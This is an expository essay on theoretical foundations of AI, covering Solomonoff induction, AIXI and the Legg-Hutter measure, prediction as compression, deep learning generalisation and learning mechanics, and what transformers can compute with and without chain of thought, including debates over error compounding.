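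Suppose the program that alternates forever is 10 bits long and the other is 15 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the shorter program starts with odds of 32 to 1. If these were the only candidates, the method would give the next digit a 32/33 probability of being 0, or about 97%. A 1 would rule out the shorter program and leave all the weight on the longer one.

This method learns fast. Suppose a program of N bits produces the sequence, and the predictor always picks the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake rules out programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program keeps its weight of 2^(−N), so the predictor can make at most N mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved a similar limit for sequences that involve chance. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program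 that describes the source, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to no more than about 0.693 × K over an endless sequence, or about 693 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

However, no computer can calculate M, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify the programs that never finish.

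The weights also depend on the programming language. In another language the 15-bit program might need only 8 bits, and the odds would become 4 to 1 in its favour. A program can always run in a different language through an interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits, so theorists often ignore the difference. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. An interpreter of 1,000 bits could shift the starting odds by a factor of 2^1000, and a learner might need a lot of data to undo that.

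### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

A predictor doesn't do anything with its predictions. Marcus Hutter, a mathematician who now works partly at Google DeepMind, combined Solomonoff's method with the theory of rational decisions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave arguments that the result, an agent called AIXI, is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. At every step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. At step k of a life that ends at step m, it chooses the action

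aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−L(q))

The symbol in round brackets after each max or Σ shows what that operation ranges over. Each q is a program that could be the agent's world. It takes in the agent's actions and prints what the agent perceives. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print a given history, including everything the agent has already seen. The square brackets contain the future rewards. The operations on the left work like a careful chess player's planning. At each step until the end, they take the best option where the agent acts and a weighted average where the world responds.

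Suppose that only two worlds remain, a 10-bit one and a 15-bit one, and that AIXI can pull one of two levers. In the 10-bit world, lever A pays 1 coin and lever B pays nothing. In the 15-bit world, A pays nothing and B pays 100 coins. The expected payment is 32/33 × 1 = 0.97 coins for A and 1/33 × 100 = 3.03 coins for B, so AIXI pulls B. If B pays nothing, AIXI rules out the 15-bit world and pulls A from then on. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it explores whenever what it might find is worth more than what it gives up by trying.

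Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the same idea into the measure of intelligence that Marcus and his co-authors cite. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they based it on what they found in common among psychologists' definitions. Their formula gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Perfect performance adds 1/1,024 to the score if that program is 10 bits long, and 1/32,768 if it is 15 bits long. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises the same weighted sum. Genewein and colleagues use the measure as a scale, placing AGI some way below AIXI and superintelligence between the two. By AGI they mean a system at about the median human level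 on most cognitive tasks.

The weights are the most debatable part of the formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. The principle is sensible for guessing which world one is in, but much less obviously so for deciding which tasks should count. Running a hospital would take an enormous program to describe, so success at it adds almost nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter's defenders could answer that an agent good enough to do well across simple environments would also learn to run a hospital, but that prediction does not follow from the formula.

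Deutsch would object to AIXI for a different reason. It receives its rewards from outside and never evaluates whether they are worth pursuing, so by his standard it doesn't think at all, even though it is meant to be the most intelligent agent possible.

AIXI also can't properly reason about itself. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI, so none of those worlds contains it. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory covers agents that are part of their world and share it with similar agents.

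Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and attempts to build something similar show how far it is from a practical program. His own bounded version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but the computation doubles with every extra bit of length. At 100 bits, about as much information as 13 typed characters, it would have to consider around 10^30 programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, which looks only for simple patterns in recent events and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the formula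 for measuring intelligence is also hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approach the score in the limit.

### Why good prediction is good compression

Data compression links this theory to language models. Suppose two people have the same language model and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first words in proportion to the model's probabilities. If the model gave the actual first word a probability of 0.5, that word occupies half the line. The sender divides this half among the possible second words in the same way. If the actual second word had a probability of 0.25, the remaining segment has a length of 0.125. To identify the text, the sender sends a number that falls inside the final segment. A shorter segment takes more digits to identify, and one of length 0.125 takes about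 3 bits. The receiver runs the same model, draws the same segments and reads off the words.

A word with probability p therefore takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is the loss from pretraining in different units. The model that gave the right token a probability of 0.1 had a loss of 2.3, which is 3.3 bits after dividing by 0.69. Every reduction in the average loss shortens the compressed text by the same proportion. The best predictor is also the best compressor, as *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) explains in its account of Solomonoff's method. Hutter considers the link so close that in 2006 he set up a prize for compressing a file of Wikipedia text, to encourage research on intelligence.

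Language models are good at compressing even data they were not built for. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress pieces of photographs and recordings of speech. It reduced the photographs to 43% of their original size and the speech to 16%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 59%, and FLAC, a format designed for sound, reduced the speech to 30%.

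But the receiver needs the model as well. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, and each test file was 1 gigabyte. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, confirmed that large models compress worse than standard compressors once the model's size is counted, and looked for smaller transformers that could compete. The 140 gigabytes matter for the theory because Solomonoff's weighting favours short programs.

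The sender could instead transmit the training code, which is short, rather than the weights, and both sides could train the same model as the text arrives. Apart from the code, the compressed size is then the loss that the model accumulates while it learns. By this count, a network that learns quickly is a good compressor however many weights it has, and learning speed is also what matters for general intelligence.

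### Does pretraining approximate the ideal?

Genewein and colleagues argue that it does, up to a point. Their argument starts with which forecasts minimize the loss. Suppose developers train a network to predict coin tosses. Half of the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the network isn't told which. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.729 with the biased coin and 0.125 with the fair one. So after three heads, the probability that the coin is biased is 85%, and the best forecast for another head is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.84. Any other forecast would raise the average loss, so a sufficiently flexible and well-trained network will output 0.84. The network can adjust its forecast to the evidence for each hypothesis while its weights stay fixed, because the evidence is in its input.

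If developers replaced the two coins with all possible programs, each drawn as often as Solomonoff's weights require, the best forecast would be Solomonoff's, and a network that reached the lowest possible loss would reproduce it. Because internet text comes from a huge variety of sources, Genewein and colleagues think pretraining can count as an approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They also cite results from 2023 and 2026 which suggest that a strong enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with planning and search added to do the rest.

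Grau-Moya and colleagues tested part of this idea by training transformers and several older kinds of network on sequences of 256 symbols from three sources. The simplest source chose each symbol at random, with odds that depended on the symbols just before it. The optimal predictor for this source is known, and the largest transformer matched it almost exactly. The second source consisted of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and the largest transformer did better on them than any other network. For the third source, the researchers generated random programs in a tiny programming language and trained the networks on the programs' output. Transformers trained on this output did slightly better on the algorithmic tasks, which were not in their training data.

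The transformers failed when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256. An ideal predictor would have become more accurate with more evidence. The LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, performed better on the first source. The experiment supports the claim that networks can learn to weigh hypotheses, but it also shows that a transformer can match the ideal predictor on the lengths it trained on without learning the general method. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's method.

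Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much harm a small departure from the ideal can do. Let η be the excess loss of a trained model, in bits, and w the weight of a particular environment in its training mix. The model's total squared error in that environment is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

With η = 0.01 and w = 1/1,024, the two terms in brackets are 10 and 10.24. With w at one in a billion, they are about 30 and 10 million. Li and Teng proved that errors this large can occur. A predictor could be perfect except after some very rare opening, where it guesses at random. Training would hardly penalise this because the opening is so rare, but in an environment that always starts that way, the predictor would keep guessing for a very long time. The extra error averaged over all environments, weighted by w, is only of the order of η.

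This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that any real model fails this way. But it explains how a model can do very well on average and badly in unusual situations, even with the right training objective. Li and Teng also show that the problem shrinks if developers add training data for the rare cases they care about. That works for the cases they can foresee.

Training can also fail to find the best network. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw et al. (2026) designed a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions, in line with Solomonoff's theory. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find it from random starting weights.

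Genewein and colleagues say that their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. They accept that universal AI has not been the main driver of modern AI, and they list continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning as weaknesses of current models. Still, their argument counts against the common objection that predicting the next token is too trivial a goal to produce intelligence, because in the limit, with the right data, nothing could learn better than a perfect predictor. But it doesn't show that internet text is the right data, or that any practical network comes close to the limit.

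### The puzzle of generalisation

Universal AI explains why a learner should prefer simple explanations. Nobody programmed this preference into neural networks, and for a long time theory suggested that large ones would merely memorise their training data.

In a 2017 paper, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with about 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but it was right on only about 10% of new pictures, the same as guessing. When trained on the correct labels, the same network was right on 86% of new pictures, even without the usual techniques to discourage memorising.

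One standard guarantee in learning theory limits the gap between a learner's performance on training data and on new data, based on how well the learner could fit random labels. A learner that can fit them perfectly gets no guarantee. This network fit random labels, so it could have memorised the real pictures too, and the theory did not explain why it instead learned to recognise frogs in new pictures.

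Textbooks also taught that a model's errors on new data first fall and then rise as the model grows, because a model that is too flexible fits the noise in its data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin, who later co-wrote the *Nature* comment on AGI, and his colleagues showed that the errors can peak when the model is just large enough to fit all its training data, then fall again as the model grows further. They called this double descent. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found it in modern image networks and transformers, and showed that near the peak, more training data could make a model worse.

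Fitting a curve through ten slightly inaccurate measurements helps show why. A formula with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all ten points in only one way, and the curve usually swings wildly between them. A formula with a thousand adjustable numbers can pass through the points in infinitely many ways. If training starts with small numbers, it tends to end with numbers that are still small, which usually gives a smoother curve.

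Part of the answer, then, is that training is more likely to reach some solutions than others. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say researchers widely believe that networks are biased towards simple functions, but have described this bias precisely only in special cases. They list as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some definite measure of complexity, and name the length of the shortest program that computes the function as one candidate. If that were the right measure, it would connect the theory of real networks to Solomonoff's theory.

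### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues believe that a theory of deep learning is on its way and propose to call it learning mechanics. They want it to resemble physics by predicting averages and totals over a whole network rather than what happens to each weight. They base their optimism on five kinds of results: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, the theory of training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

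The most useful of the solvable networks leave out the nonlinear steps between layers. In the smallest case, a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and it has to learn to multiply by s. While both weights are small, they grow exponentially at a rate proportional to s. In the time the weights for a weak pattern (s = 1) grow 2.7-fold, those for a strong one (s = 3) grow 20-fold. A network therefore learns stronger patterns in its data before weaker ones. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that a network learning facts about living things separated animals from plants before it separated one bird from another. Ordinary networks often learn in the same order, which helps explain why they pick up broad regularities before they memorise exceptions.

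Physicists can describe a gas without following its molecules, because with enough molecules the individual differences average out. Networks simplify in a similar way when theorists treat their layers as infinitely wide. This limit has two versions, depending on how the network scales its output. In the "lazy" version, each weight hardly moves, and the network combines features it had by chance at the start. Theorists can solve this case, and it reproduces double descent. In the "rich" version, the network develops new features, as real networks do, but the mathematics is much harder.

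The empirical laws include scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computation, and a regularity in how the loss curves during training. Near its minimum, the loss can be treated as a valley with curvature h. Each step of training multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is now the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. If η is 0.1 and h is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weights overshoot to the other side but end up closer to the bottom. If h is 21, the factor is −1.1 and every step takes them further away. Training should therefore fail in any valley with a curvature above 2/η, which is 20 here. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on all their data at once, the curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Later work explained that it stops rising because the growing swings push the weights towards flatter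 ground. It is still unclear why the curvature rises at all in realistic networks.

Some evidence suggests that different networks behave in similar ways. Two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models. If very different networks arrive at similar results, a simple explanation may apply to them all. But Simon and colleagues caution that the similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

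### When theory guided practice

Theory has had its clearest practical success with hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate. Bad settings can ruin a training run, and a company can't afford to train its largest model dozens of times to find good ones. It would like to find the best settings on a small model and reuse them on the large one, but this fails with the usual methods because the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider.

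The reason can be seen in a single unit that adds up signals from the layer below. If each signal is about 1 and a training step changes each weight by about the learning rate, as the most common training algorithm does, the effects of those changes tend to add up. With 100 signals and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the unit's output by about 100 × 0.01 = 1. With 10,000 signals, the same learning rate changes it by about 100, which is enough to make training fail. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the change back to about 1. The random starting weights need a different correction because they partly cancel one another, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of signals.

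Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues looked for the corrections for each part of a network that would let it keep learning new features at infinite width. They found essentially one answer, which they called the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. In 2022 a team from Microsoft and OpenAI tried it on language models. They chose the settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search for settings took only 7% as much computation as the main training run. In another test, the team used settings from a model with 13 million weights to train a version of the language model BERT with 350 million, and improved on its published results.

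In this case, engineers used a calculation about infinitely wide networks, which nobody can build, to work out how to train real ones. But the theory does not fully explain why the method works. Simon and colleagues point out that real networks are far narrower, relative to the amount of data, than the theory assumes. They add that the method works only because the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows.

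### Does a missing explanation block progress?

Successes like this are rare. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning and engineers still find most methods by trial and error. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a post by the company where Simon works, states that developers now use µP in production-scale training of language models, but it does not name any of the models. The basic rule needs only the few lines of arithmetic above, as sceptics can point out, and no infinite networks. But that arithmetic had been available for decades, and engineers had not worked out the whole set of rules before theorists went looking for them.

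The more important objection for AGI is that learning mechanics is mostly not about what models can do. Its researchers try to predict quantities such as the average loss, and they cannot yet predict even how fast the loss will fall as a model grows. Simon and colleagues compare their field to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of what models can do to psychology. A physics of networks might make training cheaper and more reliable, but even a complete one might not predict whether a larger model will be able to run a company. It would not resolve Bergen's complaint, which was about predicting abilities.

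Engineers may not need such an explanation to succeed, and LeCun's example of the steam engine supports this. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and thermodynamics took its modern form around 1850. By then, engineers in Cornwall's mines had made their engines lift several times as much water per bushel of coal, largely by comparing published results and copying what worked. AI researchers who compare benchmark scores make progress in much the same way.

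The Cornish engineers, however, had two advantages over AI researchers. They could measure exactly what they wanted, since the mine owners cared about water and coal, whereas AI benchmarks may not measure general intelligence. Their engine also already did its job, so every improvement made it do that job more cheaply. Whether the present recipe can reach AGI at all is disputed, so Dreyfus's warning about climbing hills applies.

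Thermodynamics eventually showed engineers how far an engine was from the best possible one and which change would help most, which trial and error had not done. Carnot's theory implies that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C can reach at most 1 − 303/373, or 19%. Raising the steam to 200 °C raises the limit to 36%. The theory also ruled out perpetual motion machines, which inventors had spent centuries trying to build.

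Genewein and colleagues compare universal AI to thermodynamics, which did not include instructions for building a combustion engine. But thermodynamics provides a usable benchmark, and universal AI does not. Carnot's ideal engine, like AIXI, is impossible to build, but engineers can calculate its efficiency from temperature measurements and compare it with a real engine's. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score, say what fraction of it a language model reaches, or tell from the formula which change to a transformer would raise that fraction.

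## What can a transformer compute in principle?

Researchers use complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute, to study which problems a transformer could solve if training found the best possible weights. This question is narrower than the one universal AI addresses, but the answers are more exact. They depend on whether the model must reply at once or can write out intermediate steps first.

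### Answering in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) blamed this "constant number of computational steps" for what he called the weak representational power of language models.

Theorists make the point precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its single input. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output, so it measures how many steps must happen in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the depth stays the same for inputs of every length and the number of gates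 grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers all belong to TC⁰, because many gates can work in parallel.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The main step in the proof is handling attention, which averages values from many positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits need majority gates to compute such an average, but can do so in a fixed depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be simulated by a circuit of fixed depth.

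The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling of the text adds a fixed number of bits. If attention is spread equally over a million tokens, each gets a weight of one millionth, and about 20 bits are enough to count to a million. If the precision stays fixed, these weights eventually round to zero as the input grows. The transformer is then in a weaker class called AC⁰, which has no majority gates and can't take a majority vote over a long input. Real chips use fixed precision, so the assumption favors the transformer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) found that the limit still holds at precisions far beyond anything practical.

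The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Most complexity theorists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Claims that a one-pass transformer cannot solve some problem in P usually depend on a conjecture of this kind.

### Tracking five objects

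The model reads a long list of swaps applied to five objects and has to give their final order. If the objects start as ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, and then swapping the second and third gives BCADE. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

With only two objects, the model can take a shortcut by counting the swaps, which attention can do in a fixed number of layers. The order has changed if the count is odd and stayed the same if it is even. Shortcuts also exist for three and four objects, but mathematicians know of none for five. *M²RNN* (2026) explains that tracking five objects is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, where circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Unless NC¹ turns out to equal TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through lists of every length.

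This matters outside puzzles. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) cites chess notations that list only the moves, leaving the reader to work out the position, and computer programs that repeatedly change the values of their variables.

But a limit that covers every length may not matter at the lengths used in practice. A transformer can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, a method that *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes for the simpler task of telling odd from even. A list of 1,000 swaps shrinks to 500 combined rearrangements, then to 250, and to a single one after ten rounds. A million swaps would take 20 rounds. If each round took one or two layers, a model with several dozen layers could handle any list that fits in its context window, provided that it learned this method in training.

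Language models also avoid many problems of this kind by looking back at earlier text. To work out who has the keys at the end of a story, a model can often find the last sentence that mentions them instead of tracking them throughout. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* says that this ability to re-examine the input is the main reason transformers do so well despite their weakness.

### Writing out the steps

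The task becomes much easier if the model writes down the order after each swap. Each new order then depends only on the previous order and the next swap. Five objects have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case, and a small network inside the transformer can store it. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 written orders and no extra layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this works for any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of possible states. The hard part of the proof is showing how the model finds its place in the input. In their construction, attention computes how many steps the model has written and uses that number to look up the matching input symbol.

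The method extends to Turing machines, which also have a tape to write on. At each step, the transformer records only the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, so it doesn't need to store the whole tape. To read a square later, it adds up the moves to find its current position, looks for the last time it was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then.

What a model can solve depends on how many steps it may write. The following results, for an input of n tokens, come from work by Merrill and Sabharwal and from results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected.

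| Written steps | Number for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | About 1,000 | Everything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | A million for n², a billion for n³ | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Everything any computer can |

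The row for P is the most important. It means that a transformer that writes out enough steps can solve any problem a conventional computer can solve in a reasonable time, by theorists' broad standard of "reasonable". One example is checking whether a route exists between two places in a network of one-way streets, which theorists believe a transformer cannot do if it answers in one pass.

The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the best matches and ignores everything else. It also changes the standard design in two ways. Each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and a step that rescales the signals can act on part of a vector. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for as many steps as the proof requires would probably be impractical.

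These results weaken LeCun's objection about constant computation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he accepted that a model's computation grows with the number of tokens it produces, but objected that a model, unlike a person, does not spend more effort on harder questions. That was a fair description of most models at the time. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write longer chains of thought when a problem needs them.

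There is also no good reason to think that people can do anything here that a transformer could not. A person who hears 1,000 swaps would probably need pencil and paper too. Brains also have limited time, and no known human skill depends on quickly solving large problems outside P.

### Turing completeness

A machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given unlimited time and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proved that transformers can be Turing-complete. The proof used hard attention, which selects only the best match, and numbers of unlimited precision to record positions. With fixed precision, the model has only finitely many labels for positions, so the same design is no longer Turing-complete.

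Newer proofs assume more realistic machines. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved Turing completeness for transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, provided the model can also take account of how far apart two tokens are. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) contains a construction that handles inputs of any length using numbers with limited digits. The construction spaces the attention scores so far apart that every weight except the largest rounds to zero. It records distance as an angle that wraps around a circle, so the number never grows too large to store.

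However, a system can be Turing-complete without being intelligent. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is one example. In the same interview, LeCun described his preferred design as Turing-complete. A transformer that writes out its steps is also Turing-complete, so this property is no reason to prefer his design.

### Rival designs with the same limit

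Transformers are limited to TC⁰ because they compute in parallel, which also made them practical to train on huge amounts of text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* suggests that any design parallel enough to train at that scale may face a similar limit.

State-space models are an example. They read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Most of them update the summary by a linear rule, which speeds up training because a computer can process many positions at once. *M²RNN* explains that two common types cannot track five objects in one pass either, if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. One type applies the same update whatever the next token is, and the other updates each number in the summary independently of the others.

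Some recurrent networks with nonlinear updates can do the task, but they have to process the input one position at a time, which makes them slower to train. A transformer can process all positions in parallel during training, then work step by step when it answers by writing a chain of thought.

### What training finds

The limits above apply to every trained transformer, but the positive results do not, because theorists choose the weights by hand and training may not find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal make the same point about their own result.

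Researchers often test what a model has learned by looking at length generalisation, which is how well it handles longer examples of a task than those it was trained on. After training on lists of up to 50 swaps, a model that has learned how to track swaps should manage 200, while one that has learned a shortcut for short lists will fail. The transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained had trouble with test sequences four times as long as those in training.

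A larger model may not handle longer inputs any better. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that success on longer inputs varies by task and, in many cases, is not determined by the model's size or the number of training examples. The formulas for a model's average loss do not predict whether it will succeed on longer inputs.

One explanation uses RASP, a small programming language whose commands correspond to operations that a transformer can perform. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) recounts a conjecture by Hattie Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short enough RASP program solves the task. Counting the a's in a text takes a short program, but other tasks need awkward ones. The conjecture would explain why a transformer can generalise to longer inputs on one task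 but not on another that looks equally hard to a person.

Jiang and colleagues brought the theory of what transformers can express closer to the theory of what they can learn. They built their proof from a version of RASP that matches the transformers expected to generalise to inputs longer than those in training, and showed that even this restricted kind can run any program. They also trained transformers on tasks that need harder arithmetic than counting, and the results supported the theory. Their work is more encouraging than the older proofs, although results from a few trained transformers don't show that training would find a solution to every such task.

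*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026) shows that if two transformers with fixed precision give the same answers on every input up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of every length. For comparison, a four-digit odometer and a five-digit one agree for the first 9,999 kilometres, and only a longer journey reveals the difference. A test long enough to bring out everything that both machines can do would reveal any difference between them. Training examples of that length can be more useful than a large number of short ones.

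The guarantee in this form is hard to use because it requires the model to match the correct answers on every possible input up to the critical length. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, there are more than 10³⁰ inputs of up to 100 symbols. The paper also derives guarantees for models that have seen only a sample of inputs, as in any real training run.

### Do errors multiply?

Even if training finds a good method, a model that writes 1,000 steps has 1,000 chances to go wrong. LeCun's best-known argument against language models starts from this. Let e be the probability that any new token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. For an answer of n tokens, the slides of his Harvard lecture give

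P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, 1,000 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and with a rate of 1%, about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that this accumulation of errors was not fixable "without a major redesign". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this conclusion in September 2025.

The arithmetic of the error-compounding argument is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the podcast interview.

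The assumption about recovery matters most, and it affects what e means. If a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112 and then corrects this to 102, it has produced a wrong token but can still reach the right answer, so by LeCun's definition it has not left the set of correct answers. So e is the chance of a mistake that the model never corrects, which may be far smaller than the chance of a mistake. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, makes a similar point about models that reason at length before they answer.

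Suppose a language model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance per step of recovering. Over a long chain, it will be on track about 95% of the time (0.20/(0.20 + 0.01)), and adding more steps won't lower that share. Miranda proposes testing a mathematical model that includes recovery against LeCun's formula on real systems, especially those with a checker that rejects invalid steps.

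Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. They cite measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and they expect the error rate on the rest to fall towards zero. If 100 tokens out of 1,000 carry a 1% risk and the others none, the chance of getting them all right is 37%, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But if the share of risky tokens stays at 10%, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, at a tenth of the rate. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the share shrinks as texts get longer. They acknowledge that they combined other researchers' findings and did not fit their formula to data.

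One error can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best one had made an error in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more mistakes later, and larger models did not overcome this effect.

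*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how errors compound when each one slightly raises the chance of the next. If the error rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 1% of its value at each step, it reaches about 2% by step 300. These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper does not fit the formula to any model. The damage an error does also depends on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that a mistake in code often affects only nearby lines, while a bad choice early in a poem can spoil the whole poem.

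In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models that reason before they answer largely avoided the spiral and could do more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, managed more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also find a reason for optimism in LeCun's formula. A model that is right 99% of the time per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing about 693. This gain looks trivial on a short test but makes the feasible task ten times longer, which may help explain why measured task lengths have grown so fast.

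Developers can also add error correction from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked for each move separately, showed the model only the information needed for that move, and sampled answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong ones agree with each other, the right move wins the vote with probability

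1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99%, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per move to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake. A lead of four cuts the error rate to about one in 100 million and raises the chance to 99%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The real system completed all the moves without an error, using fairly small models that had not been trained to reason.

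That result shows that a system built on a language model can complete a long task even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, but it does not show that such a system can handle every long task. Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves, and they chose a puzzle in which two answers are easy to compare. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model misunderstands a contract in the same way every time, adding votes will not correct the error. Hiding the history from the model at each step also means that it may be unable to detect an earlier wrong move, a problem that *LEAD* (2026) calls the "no-recovery bottleneck."

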